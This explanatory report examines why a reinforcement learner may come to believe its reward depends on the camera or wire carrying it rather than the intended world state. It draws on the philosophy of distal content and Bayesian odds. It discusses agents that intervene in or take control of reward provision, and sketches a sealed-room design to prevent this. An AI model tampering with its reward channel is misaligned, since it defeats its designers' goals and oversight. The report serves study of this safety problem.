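# Proximal and Distal Reward Hypotheses: The Problem of Distal Content in Reinforcement Learning

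## How a reward reaches an agent, and what it might measure

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to maximize the total of a number it receives, called the reward. Its designers intend the reward to indicate something about the world, such as whether a patient has recovered or a robot has picked up a piece of litter. From its own experience, the agent could form two hypotheses about what determines the reward. The distal hypothesis is that the reward depends on the condition of the world that the designers care about. The proximal hypothesis is that it depends on something nearer the agent, such as the reading of the sensor through which the reward arrives. Both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received as long as the sensor works and nobody interferes with it. But if the agent can interfere with the sensor, the proximal hypothesis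 gives it a reason to do so that the distal hypothesis does not.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that an advanced agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that this gives the agent an incentive to take control of the sending. They use the terms distal and proximal "model". In a podcast interview for Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen traced the names to the problem of distal content, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about why a thought concerns an object and not the stimulus that the object causes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne wrote in The Conversation that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with the survival of humanity.

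### Learning from a number

The underlying problem predates computers. The article in The Conversation recounts that in 1933 the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to successive patients to cure as many as possible. Choosing a treatment is the action and a cure is the reward. Giving a patient the treatment that looks worse so far may mean missing a cure, but it also yields information that could save later patients. Every reinforcement learner faces some version of this trade-off between exploring to learn more and exploiting what it already knows.

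*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, describes the general case (Sutton and Barto, 2018). At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later it receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Unlike in supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer for each training example, nobody tells the agent which action was correct. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, which maps situations to actions or to probabilities of taking each action.

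One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go home and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A robot that looked no further than the next reward would never go home, because recharging earns nothing, while waiting earns a little on average. So the agent has to maximise a sum of future rewards, the *return*. For a task without a natural end, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same book, defines it as

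$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. The discount rate sets the agent's *time horizon*, that is, how far ahead rewards still count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.6% of its face value; with $\gamma = 0.99$, for about 61%. At $\gamma = 0$ only the very next reward counts, and the textbook term for such an agent is "myopic". Cohen's argument concerns agents with long horizons.

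The textbook counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, and so does whatever computes its reward, even if all of these sit inside the robot's casing. Sutton and Barto put the reward computation outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to rewrite it at will. The agent can still affect things in its environment, as the robot does when it moves the drink cans. A camera or a wire that carries the reward is also an object in the environment, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could affect it by ordinary physical means.

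### Acting with and without a model of the world

A *model-free* agent learns by trial and error alone. It tries actions and repeats the ones that reward has tended to follow, without learning why reward followed them. A *model-based* agent also has a *world-model*, which predicts observations and rewards from the agent's actions. The agent plans by using this model to work out what would probably follow from several courses of action, then takes the one with the highest predicted return.

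Programs for chess and Go come with the rules of the game built in, so they start with most of a world-model. Cohen told Hear This Idea that "optimal control" would be a better name for what they do. Nobody can give an agent the rules of the real world, so it has to learn a model, using the record of what it did and what came next as training data.

Any single model learned like this might be wrong. A careful agent would therefore keep several and weigh them by how probable each one is. The most general version of the idea is AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, one of the three authors of the 2022 paper. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the definition. Let $\nu$ stand for a candidate world-model and $w(\nu)$ for the weight it has before any data come in. The agent's overall prediction is the mixture

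$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

in which $a_{1:t}$ are the actions up to time $t$ and $e_{1:t}$ are the observations and rewards that came back. AIXI follows whichever policy has the highest expected return under this mixture. As data arrive, weight shifts towards the models that predicted them well. Suppose two models start level, and one gave a probability of 0.9 to what then happened while the other gave it 0.3. Their weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

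AIXI's starting weights favour simpler environments, as *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains, and the measure of simplicity is roughly the length of the shortest program that would generate the environment. No real computer could run AIXI, because it considers every computable environment at once. It is still a useful idealisation here because the agent starts out unsure about the reward as well as about the rest of the world. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes this explicit, and adds that actions which reduce the uncertainty help the agent get more reward later. The agent therefore has a reason to explore without a separate instruction to do so.

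*A Model-Free Universal AI* constructs another idealised learner, a counterpart to AIXI that weighs predictors of the return instead of models of the environment. Such an agent has hypotheses about how much reward will follow an action, but it need not have any about where the reward comes from. It therefore need not have either the distal or the proximal hypothesis, since both are about the reward's source.

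### The magic box

Suppose the designers want an agent to make the world better. Nobody can measure how good the world is, and any attempt to report it might contain errors. To set this problem aside, Cohen imagines a magic box whose display always correctly shows how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1.

To get the number into the agent, the designers point a camera at the display. Character-recognition software turns the camera's image into a number, which enters the agent's computer, where the learning algorithm treats it as reward. When the world rates 0.62, the display shows 0.62, the image contains those digits, the software extracts 0.62, and the agent receives a reward of 0.62. The *reward signal* is the number that enters the agent's computer. The *intended world state* is what the designers want that number to indicate, in this case a good world.

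Cohen argues that to tell the agent directly to make the world better, somebody would have to turn that sentence into a procedure for selecting actions. He had seen no convincing proposal for doing so, though he did not call it impossible. Chat assistants do follow typed instructions, but developers trained ChatGPT partly by rating pieces of text and pushing the system towards higher ratings, so its training also relied on a number sent through a channel. Replacing the box with economic statistics, or with a person who types in how satisfied they are, would still require a physical system to carry the information to the agent.

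An agent that has run for a while and is trying to work out what its rewards depend on could consider at least two hypotheses. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. Since the box is never wrong, this means that the reward equals how good the world is. The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number in the camera's image. These two are enough to show the problem, but Cohen points out that there are more, one for each link in the chain. For example, the reward might equal whatever travels down the wire after the character recognition.

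So far the number the camera reads has always matched the number on the box, so the agent's history gives it no reason to prefer either hypothesis. The hypotheses would predict different rewards only if something got between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a different number on it.

### Why the box has to be perfect

Much of the worry about reward in AI concerns rewards that designers chose badly. In an exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook, a designer wants a robot to escape from a maze and gives it a reward of 1 for getting out and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot doesn't improve, because every escape earns the same total of 1, however long it takes. Subtracting 1 for every step spent in the maze would fix this by making quicker escapes earn more. Sutton and Barto similarly warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take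 them even when doing so loses the game, so it should be rewarded only for winning.

Failures like these are called misspecified reward or specification gaming. The best-known example is probably a boat in a video game that collects bonus items and neglects the race. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he dislikes the label "specification gaming" for his problem because it suggests that a designer could have avoided it by thinking harder. With the magic box, more thought would not help. The number on the display is right in every situation, including ones nobody foresaw, and the agent has received the correct reward each time, but the ambiguity remains.

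A designer can repair the maze or the chess program by changing which events earn reward, but no such change takes the camera out of the chain. This difference remains even if one says that the designers made a mistake by wiring the agent to a camera, and so really rewarded a certain kind of image. In a sense they did, but every reward reaches its agent through some physical process. Every reward would then be misspecified, and "misspecified" would no longer mean an error that anyone could correct.

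Goal misgeneralisation is more closely related. In the example from the interview, an agent is trained with rewards for reaching a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. When the star moves, the agent still heads right. Here too, the training data fitted two goals equally well, reaching the star and heading right. Cohen thinks this agent settled on one goal when it should have continued to treat both as possible, and he expects more advanced agents to make this mistake less often. His own argument is about an agent that does treat both as possible.

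### "The reward hypothesis" is a different claim

In this report, a reward hypothesis is a hypothesis an agent could hold about what its rewards depend on. In the reinforcement learning literature, the phrase usually refers to Richard Sutton's claim about what rewards can express, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

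Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, and prove that a reward depending only on the agent's latest experience can capture those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires the preferences to rank every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable, in which case no reward function of this kind could express a goal that involves both. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) disputes another axiom, independence, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are combined with the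 same chance of a third outcome. It argues that an animal's drives work as minimum requirements and so violate this axiom.

In this literature, the question of what a reward means has a different sense. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change how the agent ranks policies, or ways of behaving. On their account, rewards get their meaning from that ranking.

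Suppose Sutton's claim is true without exception, some reward function exactly expresses "make the world as good as possible", and the magic box displays its values. The agent still has only the numbers that arrived through the camera, and those fit a reward function defined over camera images just as well as one defined over states of the world.

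## Why a thought is about the object and not the stimulus

Cohen took his two names from a puzzle about ordinary perception. When somebody sees a cow, light bounces off the cow and forms a cow-shaped image on the retina. Signals then travel along the optic nerve and produce a brain state, which we can call the cow-thought. The cow is a distal cause of the cow-thought, while the light, the retinal image and the nerve signals are more proximal causes. All of them help cause the thought, but the thought is only about the cow. Explaining why is known as the distality problem, or the problem of distal content.

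Philosophers call what a mental state is about its *content*, and the content determines when the state is accurate. Suppose a passer-by takes a painted wooden cow in a field for a real one. The passer-by's thought is false if its content is "there's a cow", but true if its content is "there's a cow-shaped image on my retina", because the wooden cow produces such an image. The passer-by's eyes and brain are in the same condition either way, so a theory that doesn't separate the two contents doesn't determine whether the passer-by has made a mistake.

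A theory of content has to explain why the passer-by's thought is about the cow, so it cannot assume that the passer-by means the cow. The theories in this debate are naturalistic. They try to explain content through causes, probabilities and evolutionary history, without assuming that anything already has a meaning. Most of them concern perceptions and beliefs, and philosophers have written less about the content of desires.

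### The crude causal theory

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed what he called the crude causal theory, which holds that the content of a type of mental state is whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause cow-thoughts, so cow-thoughts are about cows. But Justin Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019) that cow-shaped retinal images also reliably cause cow-thoughts, and the theory gives no reason to exclude them.

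The crude theory also makes error impossible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief that she usually forms when she sees a cat. Small foxes are then among the causes of that belief, so its content becomes "there's a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. Any other mistake would widen the content in the same way and make the belief true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". The problem also affects distality, since a long list of retinal images joined by "or" is another candidate for what a thought about a cow is about.

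Nobody accepts the crude theory, but one could try to improve it with probabilities. Eliasmith and Usher both proposed theories on which a brain state represents the thing with which it has the strongest statistical connection. In Usher's version, a state $R$ represents $S$ if two conditions hold:

$$P(R \mid S) > P(R \mid S') \quad \text{for every other thing } S'$$

$$P(S \mid R) > P(S \mid R') \quad \text{for every other state } R'$$

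A state represents dogs if dogs trigger it more reliably than wolves or fat cats do, and if a dog is more likely to be present when that state is active than when any other state is.

This does give each state a single content, but Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* (2020), object that the content usually lies too close to the brain. They consider a network in the fusiform face area, which neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus before they reach this area. Suppose that a face produces a certain pattern in the thalamus 95% of the time, that this pattern activates the face network 95% of the time, and that faces can activate the network only through this pattern. The probability that the network is active is then 0.95 given the pattern but only about 0.90 given a face, so by Usher's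 first condition the network cannot represent faces. This problem will arise often, because each link in a causal chain may fail.

Artiga and Sebastián give another case, in which Usher's theory has trouble accounting for error. Drone flies are harmless but look like honeybees, and some predators avoid both. Suppose that a bee and a drone fly each trigger the same state in a predator's brain 60% of the time, and that the predator meets six drone flies for every four bees. Most of the insects that trigger the state are then drone flies. On Usher's theory, the state can't represent bees, because bees don't trigger it more reliably than drone flies do. But it is hard to explain why the predator leaves a harmless meal alone unless the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous animal".

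Artiga and Sebastián suggest appealing to function. A state could correlate best with something nearby and still have the function of representing something farther away. They add that if function determines what the state represents, it is no longer clear what the correlations contribute.

### Function and the toad

Most of these philosophers favour an account on which an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. A heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help our ancestors survive, so making it is not a function. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood even if it can no longer do so. A perceptual mechanism can likewise fail at its function, so a theory that bases content on function can allow for error. Such theories are called teleosemantic.

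Karen Neander proposed a theory of this kind for sensory perception in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). Roughly, a state $R$ has the content $C$ if some mechanism has the function of producing $R$ in response to $C$. Her main example is the toad. When a worm crawls past, the T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain become active, and the toad tries to catch the worm. Ancestral toads with this mechanism caught more food, so the mechanism has the function of activating T5(2) cells in response to worms, or to something similar, and the cells' activity is about worms.

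But the mechanism responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped images on the retina. In a passage quoted in Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Neander accepts that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another was selected for doing both. So the mechanism also has the function of activating T5(2) cells in response to retinal images, and the theory implies that the cells represent those images as well as worms. Evolutionary history doesn't help us choose between the two contents, because every ancestral toad that benefited from reacting to a worm did so through its retina. Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2021) cites a mathematical proof by Martínez that the different links in such a chain are equal in fitness.

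### Worm, food or small moving thing?

Even philosophers who agree that the toad's state is about the worm disagree about which property of the worm it represents. The content might be "there's a worm", "there's something to eat" or "there's a small elongated object moving lengthwise". This is the vertical problem, and it presupposes that the state is about the worm. The distality problem, sometimes called the horizontal problem, is to explain how the state comes to be about the worm rather than the retina.

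Neander chose the small elongated object by asking which property makes the difference to the T5(2) cells. A strip of cardboard moving lengthwise activates them, although it is neither a worm nor food, and food of some other shape does not. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, explains that some of the cells that receive signals from the retina excite the T5(2) cells and others inhibit them, and the balance makes the T5(2) cells sensitive to "wormy" shapes and movements. Toads even snap at a species of red earthworm that tastes bad to them.

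Collier thinks Neander's answer is right about how the toad's vision works but does not explain its behaviour. Snapping is appropriate because wormy things are so often prey. He concludes that the state has both contents, "wormy" and "prey", each serving a different kind of explanation.

Neander's test doesn't address the distality problem. It compares several properties of a single event, the worm moving past, and picks out the property that made the cells fire. The arrival of an image on the retina is a different, slightly later event that also makes the cells fire.

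### Going back along the chain

In Neander's sense of the word, a state carries information about whatever caused it. A worm-shaped image on the retina therefore carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the image. Neander uses this asymmetry to rule out the retinal image as the content. When one candidate content of a state carries information about another, she chooses the one the information is about. For the toad, this rule leads from the nerve signals back to the retinal image, then to the light, and then to the worm.

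A theory that extends content past the stimulus to the object can also extend it too far. In *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018), Peter Schulte argues that the distality problem defeats even Neander's theory. He imagines an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to go after these insects only when they are red. The toad's visual mechanism has the function of responding to potassium-rich insects, and the redness carries information about the potassium. By Neander's rule, the content is "there's a potassium-rich snack". But Neander holds that perception represents the surfaces of things and not their hidden properties, so she would have to change the rule or give up that view.

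Carolyn Price called this the "far-out" version of the distality problem, because the content is now too far away. Garson replies that it is instead a case of the vertical problem, which a theory of distal content doesn't have to solve. In this example, everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and the question is whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium.

This seems right for Schulte's insect. But the causal chain goes back further than the insect, which is red because it ate a plant containing potassium. The plant is a separate object, just as the retina is. If the redness carries information about the plant, and toads did well because that information was reliable, Neander's rule seems to favour the plant over the insect. No one thinks that a toad looking at an insect sees a plant. So a solution needs some way to exclude causes that come before the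 object in the causal chain, whatever one decides about the potassium.

### Several routes to one state

Fred Dretske had taken a different approach in *Misrepresentation* (1986). He first conceded the point for simple creatures. Some bacteria contain a tiny magnet that aligns them with the Earth's magnetic field. Such a bacterium has only one way of detecting north, so nothing about it makes its internal state a sign of north rather than of the magnet's position. Dretske thought there was no principled way to say which it represents.

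Other animals can detect the same thing in two ways. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which is enough to put its brain into a state $R$. The content of $R$ can't be the visual stimulus, because $R$ often occurs when the rat hears the snake without seeing it. It can't be the sound either, for the same reason. Both routes detect the snake, so the snake seems to be the only choice that isn't arbitrary.

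Dretske saw that, because of the disjunction problem, $R$ could still be about stimuli. Its content might be "there's a snake-shaped image on my retina or a rattling in my ears", since one of these is present whenever the snake triggers $R$. His answer relies on learning. Some animals have an association mechanism that lets new stimuli trigger an existing state. If the rat learns the smell of rattlesnakes, the smell begins to trigger $R$ and joins the list of stimuli, which may grow again with later learning. "There's a snake" describes the content of $R$ throughout the rat's life, while no finite list of stimuli does.

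One might object that this gives the rat two contents, a list of stimuli that changes and a snake that doesn't, and that Dretske simply decreed that the unchanging one counts. Garson thinks Dretske's wording invited this objection, and he repairs the argument by appealing to function. Rats as a species have a mechanism whose function is to produce $R$ in response to whatever stimuli the association mechanism recruits, not in response to one particular list. So the list is never the content of $R$, even for a single rat at a given time.

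The repair removes every particular list of stimuli, but the thought may still be about stimuli, because "whatever stimuli the association mechanism recruits" still describes something at the rat's senses. To conclude that the thought is about the snake, one has to add that the association mechanism has the function of recruiting signs *of snakes*. That is plausible, but one could presumably also describe its function as recruiting stimuli that tend to occur with the old ones.

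### Constant perception of changing stimuli

Schulte's own solution also depends on many stimuli leading to one state, but the stimuli all belong to a single sense. A tennis ball flying towards a player seems to stay the same size while its image on the retina grows rapidly. White paper looks white in both sunlight and a dim room. Psychologists call the processes responsible *constancy mechanisms*. The toad has one for size. An elongated object 1 cm high activates its T5(2) cells whether the object is far away and takes up 2° of the toad's field of view or is close and takes up 32°.

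Schulte argues from this that no single type of retinal image normally causes the cells to fire. The only thing present in every normal case is the object itself. If so, the mechanism has the function of responding to small elongated objects but not to any type of retinal image, and Neander's theory gives the right content after all. He adds two conditions to complete the theory:

- *Naturalness.* Where several causes are always present, the content is the most natural of them, by which he means the least disjunctive. This excludes "a 2° image or a 3° image or a 4° image" and so on.
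- *Immediacy.* If several equally natural causes remain, the content is the nearest one. This makes the toad's state about the insect's redness and not its potassium.

Garson's first complaint about the part concerning the retina is that a constancy mechanism is only one way to get from many stimuli to one state. As far as he can tell, such mechanisms always operate within one sense, while Dretske's argument works equally well for an animal that combines sight with hearing. Schulte's argument for constancy repeats Dretske's and adds nothing to justify the narrower scope. Garson grants that Schulte set out to explain only sensory perception, for which the narrower scope may be enough. He still prefers Dretske's account because he thinks a more general theory is better, other things being equal.

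His second complaint is that the naturalness condition is ad hoc. Schulte's theory allows disjunctive contents, and he removes them by adding a rule against them. Dretske needed no extra rule, since he only pointed out that some animals have association mechanisms and that the problem doesn't arise for those animals.

Schulte replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) that these criticisms fail. He also argues that the Dretskean alternative isn't viable because of what he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions. Garson's defence does depend heavily on the facts about animals. It would not cover a creature that perceives distant objects but can't recruit new stimuli, so that creature's perceptions would again be open to the disjunctive reading. Schulte's theory covers such a creature if it has perceptual constancy, but the theory needs a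 rule that favours natural properties.

### What stays constant in the light

Balthazar's objection to Schulte is more damaging than either of Garson's because it concerns how constancy mechanisms work. A visual system gets only the light that reaches the eye. The amount of that light is the brightness of the lighting multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects, so a white object in dim light and a grey one in bright light can send the same amount. To see a surface as white under changing light, the visual system must somehow separate the two factors.

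Balthazar describes an early hypothesis about how it does so. In the example, two surfaces fill the field of view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, while surface B is middle grey and reflects half. The mechanism does not use the absolute amounts of light. It treats the region sending the most light as white and grades the other region in proportion.

| Scene | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | How A and B look |
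| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | white and middle grey |
| Dimmer, still even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | white and middle grey |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | grey and white |

In the first two scenes, different amounts of light reach the eye but the colours look the same, so this is a genuine constancy mechanism. In the third scene, the same mechanism produces an illusion.

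Schulte's argument needs the white surface to be the only thing present in every case where the experience of white occurs under normal conditions. But the two normal scenes also have in common that the light from A is the brightest in view. This is a proximal fact, since it concerns the light at the eye, and it is the fact the mechanism reacts to. If ancestors with this mechanism did well, natural selection favoured responding to white surfaces by responding to the brightest light, and the argument that Neander conceded for the toad applies again.

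Neither of Schulte's extra conditions clearly helps. Immediacy favours the light, since it is nearer. Naturalness might favour the surface, if being white is simpler than being brighter than everything else in view. Balthazar doubts this. Being the brightest light in view is a relational property, not a disjunctive one, and many philosophers count the distance between two points, which is also relational, as perfectly natural.

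He also argues that the colour of a surface is still relational at the level of chemistry. An electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's current energy level and a vacant higher one. If the gap is 2 electronvolts, it absorbs visible light of that energy, and if the gap is 4, it absorbs no visible light. So a relation between energy levels determines which light the surface reflects. One could avoid this by treating the surface's overall tendency to reflect light as the relevant property. But surfaces with very different physical structures can have the same tendency, and philosophers disagree about whether such a property is natural or really a disjunction.

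Balthazar accepts that the mechanism in the table is much too crude to be the one in human eyes, but he argues that realistic models work in the same general way, by finding some more complicated feature of the incoming light that stays constant when the surface does. This is to be expected, because if $s$ is everything that reaches an animal's senses and $f$ is the processing that turns it into a brain state, then a state $R$ occurs exactly when $f(s) = R$. That equation is a condition on the stimulus, and it is met every time $R$ occurs, whatever the distant cause. So as long as the processing stays the same, no brain state can correlate with the object without also correlating with a condition on the stimulus. A defender of distal content can only argue that this condition is too unnatural to be a content, as Schulte does, or that the processing changes over time, as Dretske does.

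### What the signal is for

Neander, Dretske and Schulte all explain a state's content by looking at what produces the state. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), looks instead at what uses it. In her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and both have functions. The content is the condition in the world that explains how the consumer successfully performed its function in the past.

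Artiga illustrates the theory with the dragonfly. Certain neurons in a dragonfly stay silent until a small target crosses the right part of its field of view. When they fire, the dragonfly turns and flies to intercept the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. For simplicity, we can assume the prey is always a mosquito. The visual system is the producer and the motor system is the consumer. The motor system's function is to catch a mosquito and deliver it for digestion. It succeeded in the past because there was a mosquito where it steered. The pattern of light on the retina isn't part of that explanation, so it isn't part of the content.

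On Artiga's reading of Millikan's theory, the dragonfly's signal is about the mosquito and not the light, because its content depends on what else had to be true, given that the neurons fired, for the dragonfly to catch something. If there was a mosquito, the motor system could do its job even if a stray electrical impulse had set off the neurons and no light had reached the eye. With the right pattern of light but no mosquito, the dragonfly would have caught nothing. The light matters only because it makes the neurons fire.

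This reason for taking the mosquito as the thought's object doesn't depend on counting stimuli or on ranking properties by how natural they are. It would apply even to an animal with a single sensory route and no ability to learn. It also seems to rule out some causes more distant than the mosquito. The pond where the mosquito hatched explains why there was a mosquito, but the motor system can catch the mosquito wherever it hatched.

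Millikan's theory handles the vertical problem less well. The dragonfly's ancestors succeeded because the thing they caught was a mosquito, and also because it was nutritious, small enough to catch and not poisonous. According to Artiga, the appeal to consumers does not single out one of these properties. A similar problem may arise for background conditions such as gravity, which also had to be present for the dragonfly to catch anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an answer that has a basis in Millikan's writings. Content includes only conditions that normally vary along with the signal, which excludes gravity because it is present whether or not the neurons fire.

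A more basic doubt is whether brains divide into producers and consumers of signals at all. In a dragonfly the division is fairly clear, because one set of neurons drives the wings. In a vertebrate brain, a signal may pass through many stages, each using the output of the one before. According to the same notes, Cao and Godfrey-Smith have both questioned whether the model fits such a system. If the consumer of a signal is the next stage of visual processing, the condition that explains the consumer's success might involve the image and not the animal's prey. The answer to the distality problem would then depend on where one draws the line between producer and consumer.

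### Could it be about every link at once?

Some philosophers have wondered whether we need to choose between the candidate contents. Agar suggested that a state like the dragonfly's represents all of them together, so that it is about something small, nutritious, beneficial and so on. Collier's proposal that the toad's state has two contents is a more limited version of this idea. But extending the idea from the properties of an object to the links of a causal chain creates a problem, as the wooden cow example shows. If the passer-by's thought is about both a cow and a retinal image, it is wrong about the cow and right about the image. One could call the whole thought false because part of it is. But then a person who saw a real cow by some unusual route, without the normal image, would also be mistaken, and nobody would ordinarily say that.

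A theory must also do more than assign each mental state exactly one content. Neander observed that a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would be perfectly determinate. Artiga therefore asks for a content that roughly fits both common sense and scientific explanations, and for a principled way of arriving at it. For the distality problem, this means a reason to choose one link in the causal chain and exclude both the nearer links, such as the retinal image, and the more distant ones, such as the plant that the insect ate. The reason must come from some fact about the creature, such as its history, its abilities or how it uses the state, and not from our already knowing that the answer should be the cow.

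## Two hypotheses that fit the same rewards

An agent wired to the magic box faces a causal chain much like the toad's, running from the box through the camera to the number in its computer. It can give each link a probability of being the one that matters, and update these probabilities as rewards come in. But as long as the links all carry the same number, the agent learns nothing from its rewards about which link matters.

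### The odds after any number of rewards

At time step $t$, let $b_t$ be the number on the box, $c_t$ the number the camera sees and $r_t$ the reward the agent receives. The distal hypothesis is a world-model $\nu_D$ in which $r_t = b_t$, and the proximal hypothesis is a world-model $\nu_P$ in which $r_t = c_t$. The two models are otherwise identical. For example, they make the same predictions about how the agent's actions affect the number on the box and about what the camera would see if somebody held a sheet of paper in front of it.

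Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that a world-model need not contain anything a person would recognise as a description of the world. So any program can serve as $\nu_D$ if the rewards it predicts always match the number on the box, even if it has no component labelled "box".

The agent starts with a weight $w(\nu)$ for each model. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what then happened, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The rescaling affects both models equally, so it cancels when we divide one weight by the other:

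$$\frac{w(\nu_D \mid h_t)}{w(\nu_P \mid h_t)} = \frac{w(\nu_D)}{w(\nu_P)} \times \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\nu_D(e_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}{\nu_P(e_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, $e_k$ is the observation and reward that followed, and $h_k$ is the history up to that step. The left-hand side is the *posterior odds*, which is how much more probable the distal model is after the data. The first factor on the right is the *prior odds*, the same ratio before any data. The remaining factors are likelihood ratios, one for each step. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, evidence affects the comparison between two hypotheses only through these ratios.

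Suppose that at one step the box shows 0.62 and the camera reads it correctly, and that both models had given this a 30% chance. Then both gave a 30% chance to a reward of 0.62, and the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.3, or 1. The ratio is also 1 at every other step where $b_t = c_t$, so the product of the ratios is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Models that have given the same probability to everything observed so far are *observationally equivalent*, and no amount of further data of the same kind will change the odds between them.

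### Ten extra bits

Suppose the agent favours simple models by halving a model's prior weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose also that the proximal model takes 10 more bits to describe than the distal one, perhaps because it has to specify the camera. The prior odds are then $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the distal model. If these are the only two models, the distal one has a probability of 99.9% and the proximal one 0.1%. Both models fit the same rewards, so these probabilities are unchanged after 10,000 further rewards.

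This is unusual, because evidence normally overwhelms a prior. If a rival model started out 1,024 times as probable as $\nu_P$ but gave each reward 1% less probability, it would lose that lead in about 690 steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example in which an HIV test comes back positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. One positive result raises the probability of infection from 10% to 69% for a patient in a high-risk group, and from 0.1% to 2% for a patient in a low-risk group. More positive results, if the errors are independent, would bring both probabilities close to certainty. But if the test came back positive equally often for infected and uninfected people, the probabilities would stay at 10% and 0.1% however many times the patients took it. Likewise, an agent that only ever sees the box and the camera agree gets no evidence that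 favors one hypothesis over the other.

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if both models assign probability 1 to the camera reading the box correctly, though it stays close to 1 when the camera is very reliable. Suppose both models allow a 1-in-1,000 chance of a misreading at each step, and the agent sees the camera's image as well as the reward. The distal model then predicts that the reward will occasionally differ from the number in the image. If 10,000 rewards in a row all match the image, the odds go from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the distal model to about 22 to 1 against it. With a 1-in-a-million chance of misreading, the same 10,000 rewards would shift the odds by only about 1%.

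Some theorems guarantee that a Bayesian agent's predictions approach the truth, but they don't determine which of the two hypotheses the agent will believe either. Cohen and colleagues proved one in a 2021 paper for an agent that sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions. If the agent's models include the true environment, its predictions become accurate for the actions that it or the mentor would take. If neither would ever cover the camera, the distal and proximal models both predict perfectly, so believing either one is consistent with the theorem.

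### Where the prior odds come from

If the data don't change the odds between the two hypotheses, the odds depend entirely on the prior, and the figure of ten bits was arbitrary. Cohen told Hear This Idea that for a chess program the difference in length would be enormous. "Reward comes from winning" is a short hypothesis, while the alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a process in that computer that determines who won. However, an agent that works in the real world may need to understand cameras and computers anyway. Once it has that knowledge, it needs very few extra bits to describe the proximal hypothesis.

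The designers can also influence the odds through the agent's surroundings. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards. A model needs to represent only the room to predict events there. A model in which rewards also depend on what the agent has caused to happen outside must represent the outside world as well, which takes more memory. The paper proposes penalising models for the memory they use, strongly enough that the agent dismisses any model in which affecting the outside world would increase its reward. The claim about memory rests on an intuitive argument, not a proof.

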